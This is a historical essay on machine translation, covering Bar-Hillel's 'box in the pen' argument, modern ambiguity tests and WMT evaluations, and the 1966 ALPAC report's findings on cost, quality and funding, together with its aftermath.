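General rules reduce the knowledge that programmers have to supply, but in Wilks's approach programmers still had to write the rules and formulas by hand. Wilks thought Bar-Hillel was "surely right" that representing all human knowledge was intractable.

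### Tests with new sentences

A correct translation of "The box was in the pen" is weak evidence that a machine has the necessary knowledge. If "pen" has two possible meanings, a random guess is right half the time, and a program that always translates it as "playpen" will never get this sentence wrong. The sentence and its explanation have also been in print since 1960, so a system trained on large amounts of text may well have seen the answer. A better test uses pairs of new sentences in which the same word needs different translations.

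He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Box is in the Pen*, created a test of this kind for Chinese-to-English translation. It has 600 pairs of Chinese sentences, 200 for ambiguous words and 400 for ambiguous sentence structures. In one pair, the same word means "attack" in a sentence about soldiers attacking an enemy building and "research" in a sentence about two years of research solving a technical problem. Each sentence comes with a correct and an incorrect English translation, and the incorrect one uses the meaning that would be right in the other sentence. The researchers checked which translation a system gave the higher probability.

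Their best translation system was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, trained on nine million pairs of Chinese and English sentences. It scored the correct translation higher 60.1 per cent of the time overall and 56.5 per cent of the time for ambiguous words, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The system got both sentences right in only about a quarter of the pairs. In 69 per cent of pairs, it chose the same meaning for both sentences, so it got one right and one wrong. These pairs account for 34.5 percentage points of its 60.1 per cent accuracy, and the pairs it got fully right account for the other 25.6.

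He and colleagues also gave the English translations to language models trained on large collections of ordinary text. For 1,124 of the 1,200 items, common sense is enough to tell which translation is right without seeing the Chinese. The best model, BERT-large, chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time overall and 81.8 per cent of the time for ambiguous words. The researchers cautioned that these scores are not directly comparable with those of the translation systems. The scores are still relevant to Bar-Hillel's argument because BERT had acquired some of the necessary knowledge from text, without anyone writing out the facts or rules. The Transformer's accuracy was still rising when the researchers ran out of training data.

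These systems were small by current standards, but larger language models did not immediately remove the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Models' Machine Translation via Dynamic Focus Anchoring* (2025) reported "critical brittleness" when models translated sentences containing ambiguous, technical or unfamiliar words. A misunderstood word could affect the whole sentence, and sometimes the model produced gibberish or did not translate at all. The paper proposed pointing out the difficult words to the model. *DMDTEval* (2025) tested language models on ambiguity in texts from different fields, where a technical word may need a different translation in each.

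More recent work, such as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026: When the Labels Become the Bottleneck* (2026), has turned to the quality of the tests. The labels are the meanings that human annotators have assigned to words, and a model scores a point when it agrees with them. If the annotators make mistakes or disagree, a better model may not score higher. This research concerns only English, but Bar-Hillel pointed out that choosing the meaning of "pen" comes before translation proper.

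### Comparisons with human translators

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) provides broader evidence than tests of difficult sentences, which cannot show whether machines match human translators on average. Every year it gives many systems the same texts to translate, and human annotators assess the results. The 2025 evaluation included 30 language pairs. Its report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

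Evaluations of this kind have traditionally used human translations as references, and programs score the machines' output against them. WMT (2026) announced that any references in its 2026 task on automatic scoring would be machine translations that people had edited or an automatic process had selected and reviewed. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of WMT data published in November, gives the reason for such a change in its subtitle, "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation". It uses errors that human annotators marked in several WMT evaluations, which covered almost 97,000 rated units in 2022 alone.

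On this evidence, the best systems now exceed Bar-Hillel's standard without a post-editor, at least for the languages and texts in these evaluations. The comparison depends on the quality of the human references, which may not represent the average qualified translator. But it is much closer to the test he proposed than any single sentence like "The box was in the pen", and it contradicts his claim that FAHQT was unattainable "altogether".

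According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators in WMT's 2026 evaluation marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 machine translation systems and classed 49.1 per cent of them as major. The published data do not give the type of each error, so they cannot show how many came from a lack of extra-linguistic knowledge, or answer the question of frequency that Bar-Hillel left open in 1960.

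## The survey and the ALPAC report of 1966

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had supported machine translation research for about a decade. That October the director of the NSF, on behalf of all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise them on it. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. It submitted its findings in August 1965, and the Academy published them in 1966 as *Language and Machines*.

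John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguists Charles Hockett and Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and two former machine translation researchers, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard and David Hays of the RAND Corporation. Hockett resigned in December 1964, and Hamp joined two months later. Hutchins writes in MT News International (1996) that Oettinger and Hays had both become disillusioned with the field's progress.

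The committee thought an agency could justify paying for such research if it was good science with some relevance to the agency's work, or if it promised early practical benefits. Most machine translation projects had promised practical benefits, so the committee began by asking whether anyone needed them.

### Supply, speed and cost

The committee found no shortage of people to translate into English. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had about 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. In Washington, more than 500 translators had registered with the federal employment service, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee also wrote to 45 information centres that had supposedly been held back by a lack of translators. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly confirmed the problem, but seven of these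 blamed a lack of authorised posts and only one blamed a lack of qualified people.

The ALPAC committee found no shortage of translators, which removed one of the original reasons for the research. Bar-Hillel had accepted that reason in the early 1950s, when he described expert bilinguals as scarce. The committee added that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

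The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, in Ohio, already ran a machine translation service with post-editors. Its 43 staff produced about 100,000 words a day, but the average document took 109 days, and even a high-priority one took 44. Outside contractors took about 75 days for a typical document of 8,000 words, and JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Documents waited in queues between stages, and the computer was not the main cause of the delay. Post-editing and assembling the final pages made up over 70 per cent of the cost.

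Post-edited machine translation cost the division about $36 per thousand Russian words, excluding overheads and equipment. The division's own translators cost $40, contractors $33 and JPRS about $22. The committee could not understand why the Air Force did not simply use JPRS.

Unedited output was much cheaper, but it took longer to read. The committee weighed these two effects with a formula:

`S = CH − CM − W × N × (TM − TH)`

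Here `S` is the saving per thousand words, `CH` and `CM` are the costs of human and machine translation, `W` is the hourly cost of a reader's time, `N` is the number of readers, and `TM` and `TH` are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. With JPRS as the human alternative, the committee used costs of $21.60 for human translation and $7.63 for machine translation, $10 an hour for a reader's time, and reading times of 0.16 hours for the machine version and 0.08 for the human one. The saving is then $13.97 minus 80 cents per reader, so machine translation is cheaper only for documents with 17 readers or fewer. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations, and on this calculation the saving would have become a large loss.

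The result depends heavily on the assumption that machine output takes twice as long to read. That figure came from an experiment by Carroll in which people both read and rated each sentence. The committee also reported a study by the American Institutes for Research, in which readers of unedited machine translations were only 21 per cent slower. If this means 21 per cent more reading time, the limit rises from 17 readers to about 83. This is still well below 175, and the formula does not account for the same readers understanding 25 to 29 per cent less. But 175 copies do not necessarily have 175 readers, and the committee wanted research on translations that nobody read.

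### Measuring quality

Carroll's experiment compared three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book about machines and thought. He selected 144 sentences at random and had 36 people, half of whom knew no Russian, rate the translations. No rater saw more than one translation of the same sentence. They first scored each translation for intelligibility from 1 to 9. They then read the original, or a careful English version of it, and scored how much it added to what they had understood. A translation that left out or distorted the meaning would do badly on this second measure.

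Raters who knew no Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could grasp the general idea only "after considerable study". The translations ranked in almost the same order on the second measure. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones, but every human translation was clearly better on average.

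This was close to the comparison of averages that Bar-Hillel had called for. It supported his judgment of the systems of the time, though ratings cannot show why the machines did badly.

Some error counts in the report are more relevant to Bar-Hillel's explanation. An IBM study classified the corrections that post-editors made to four machine-translated articles. Multiple meanings and ambiguities accounted for 458 of the 1,252 corrections, or about one for every twelve words of text. But this category includes ambiguities that a better dictionary or grammar might have resolved, so the count does not show how often a translator needs extra-linguistic knowledge.

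The committee also ran a small trial of post-editing. Twenty-three translators each translated one passage from the same Russian book and post-edited a machine translation of another passage. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, six found it about the same, eight found it easier, and one was undecided between "about the same" and "easier". The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks.

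Individual results varied widely around these averages. The four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute when translating to 10.4 when post-editing, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. Post-editing therefore wasted the skills of good translators but helped weaker ones. Only one of the 23 translators seldom had to look at the Russian text, which counted against Bar-Hillel's hope that post-editors would eventually not need to know the source language.

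Hutchins criticises the committee for stressing the negative side of this inconclusive trial. In its main text, the committee quoted at length a physicist who had spent as long editing machine output as he would have spent translating. Hutchins also objects to the committee's comparison of recent output with sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration. The earlier sentences were more readable, but they had been prepared for the program, whereas the newer systems were translating an ordinary article on space biology.

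### Recommendations and comparison with the survey

The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had yet managed to translate general scientific writing by machine, and the committee did not expect anyone to do so soon. The committee recommended funding two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which it said agencies should support as science whether or not it helped translation. The second was work to improve translation in practice, including better ways to measure quality, faster human translation, studies of delays, and machine aids such as specialised glossaries.

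The committee had seen such aids in use in Europe. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the technical terms they wanted help with, and a computer printed the German equivalents in the order the terms appeared in the text. In a small test, translators without these lists took 66 per cent longer on average, and using the lists reduced errors by a third.

Reviewers at the Academy feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics too. Pierce therefore added a statement proposing 2.5 to 3 million dollars a year to fund the field at four or five centres.

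| | Bar-Hillel's survey, 1960 | ALPAC, 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of success | Quality of an average qualified translator, without editing | Useful text, without editing |
| Main argument | Translators use knowledge that machines lack | Human translation is better, plentiful and often cheaper |
| Main evidence | Visits, publications and example sentences | Prices, delays, ratings and a post-editing trial |
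| Full automation | Unattainable "altogether" | Very unlikely to come soon |
| Machine with post-editor | Likely to pay within a few years | Slow and uneconomic |
| Linguistics | Fund it for its own sake | Fund it for its own sake |

The committee's position on full automation was closer to Bar-Hillel's weak claim than to his strong one. The committee even quoted Yngve, Bar-Hillel's successor at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical.

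The disagreement about post-editing had narrowed before ALPAC was formed. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) still thought that a machine and a post-editor could probably match human quality for some language pairs, but no longer thought this economically feasible. He recommended a "judicious and modest use of mechanical aids", similar to what the committee later proposed.

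He also made a rough calculation about unedited output. Suppose a hundred scientists want to read one page, and a machine translation costs the same two pounds as a human one. If each scientist needs six minutes to read the human version and twelve to read the machine's, the machine saves two hours of a translator's time but wastes ten hours of the scientists', worth about ten pounds. The committee's formula uses the same reasoning, including the doubled reading time. But the committee took that figure from Carroll's experiment, and anyone counting the cost of bad translations might have independently thought of including the readers' time.

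### Did Bar-Hillel influence the committee?

Bar-Hillel's name does not appear in the text, appendices or witness list of the National Academy of Sciences report. The committee used the phrase "fully automatic high-quality machine translation" without giving its source. It also quoted Yngve's remark that research had met "a semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand what it was translating. This was the closest the committee came to Bar-Hillel's argument, and it did not discuss the point further.

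The personal links are stronger. Vincent Giuliano, whose thesis had supplied Bar-Hillel's figures for the cost of the Harvard program, appeared before the committee in December 1964. Hays came from RAND. Bar-Hillel had considered RAND's way of deriving rules from texts wasteful, so Hays must have had reason to know the survey, though he may not have liked it.

In *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation*, Oettinger (1963) called Bar-Hillel's critique of full automation too well known to need repeating and said he agreed with its "main outlines". So at least one member had accepted Bar-Hillel's conclusion before the committee first met.

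Oettinger's own research also gave him serious doubts about full automation. His group at Harvard had written a program that found every grammatical structure a sentence could have, and it revealed far more ambiguity than anyone had expected. One of his examples was a notice that people who apply for marriage licences "wearing shorts or pedal pushers" would be refused. Pedal pushers are a kind of trousers, but Oettinger pointed out that the sentence could also be about people who pedal "pushers" as they would bicycles, or who apply for shorts that are wearing marriage licences. The program found several more readings.

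Bar-Hillel feared that a grammar that divides sentences into adjacent parts would need an impractical number of rules. Oettinger replied that his group had cut its grammar from 3,500 rules to 2,100 while making it somewhat more powerful. He also argued that the best short-term answer to language barriers was to train more bilingual technical specialists. ALPAC's advice that scientists learn Russian is closer to this than to anything in Bar-Hillel's survey, which looked for ways to save bilingual labour.

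The committee's figures show no general fall in sponsors' spending on machine translation soon after the first version of the survey in February 1959, which suggests that the survey did not turn them against it. Air Force spending dropped from $1.4 million in fiscal year 1960 to $561,000 in 1962, but it passed $2 million in 1964. The CIA's direct grants to Georgetown rose from about $178,000 in 1959 to $439,000 in 1960, although Bar-Hillel had dismissed the claims of one of the Georgetown teams. The NSF gave the University of California at Berkeley $57,600 in 1959, $208,000 in 1960 and $249,000 in 1963.

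Several projects ended before ALPAC published its report. Hutchins lists those at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964, and notes that Georgetown received no funding after 1963. The decline therefore began before the report. These dates are consistent with a delayed effect of Bar-Hillel's criticism, but also with sponsors losing patience after years of poor results. Hutchins does not mention Bar-Hillel in his account of the report. He attributes the committee's verdict to the poor quality of the translations and to its narrow concern with the US government's need to read Russian.

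The evidence supports an indirect influence on the report. Bar-Hillel had given specialists a name for the goal and a well-known argument that it was out of reach, and Oettinger, who agreed with that argument, served on the committee. But the committee could have reached the same conclusion from its evidence on prices, delays and quality without knowing Bar-Hillel's box-and-pen example.

### After ALPAC

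According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years and persuaded the public that the field had failed. Some research continued. Josselson's project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972, and one at the University of Texas until 1975. The Georgetown system stayed in use at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a laboratory in Italy run by Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation.

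In 1971 the Air Force received *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, in which Lehmann and Stachowitz examined whether FAHQT, as Bar-Hillel had defined it, was a reasonable long-term goal. They drew on about twenty specialists, including Bar-Hillel, and concluded that computers and programming no longer presented fundamental obstacles and that the remaining problem was language.

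They described five stages of translation system, which used in turn the dictionary, grammar, meaning within the sentence, the surrounding text, and knowledge of the situation. Their example for the last stage was the German sentence *Eisenhower folgte Truman*, which can mean that Eisenhower succeeded Truman or that he obeyed him. Choosing the right meaning requires knowledge of American history. The difficulty is the same as in Bar-Hillel's "pen" example, but this is a sentence that a newspaper might actually print.

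Lehmann and Stachowitz considered the last two stages unattainable at the time. They still recommended funding, arguing that "quality translation can be achieved in the near future". These positions are consistent only if "quality" means a lower standard than Bar-Hillel's, and the participants could not agree on what it meant. Lehmann and Stachowitz also ran the Texas project, so they had an interest in the recommendation.

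At a conference for the study, Bar-Hillel disputed a claim that the output at Oak Ridge was about 80 per cent complete. He put it at 35 to 40 per cent and expected five years of linguistic work to add another 15. A participant pointed out that Bar-Hillel was judging how readable the translations were, while his opponent was judging how much information they conveyed. Bar-Hillel wanted research to continue, but on combinations of people and machines.

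In his written contribution, *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel kept his main conclusion. He wrote that the attempt to match a good human translator had "led to a dead end", because a machine would first have to understand the text. That meant taking account of who had written it, for whom, and what the writer assumed readers already knew. No adequate theory of these matters existed, and he thought one unlikely to appear soon.

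He also proposed an experiment that bears on the question he had left open in 1960. Human translators would ignore such background information, and users would judge how much worse the translations were. This would have given some measure of how much translation depends on knowledge outside the text.

In 1960 he had rejected the usual arguments for inventing an intermediate language, but he now thought that a machine would generally need one to represent what a writer had stated, asked or commanded. He did not want researchers to wait for it, because the difficulties were so great that waiting would end their work.

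Bar-Hillel's views changed most on quality. He admitted that he had used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense", since a translation might be good enough for one reader or situation but not another. In 1960 he had not believed that scientists would accept less than the existing average standard. He now thought low-quality translation without an editor was worth investigating, and wanted users to decide how much quality they would give up for speed. Lehmann and Stachowitz report that Euratom's scientists were already making this choice, and invariably asked for a machine translation overnight rather than a human one within two weeks.
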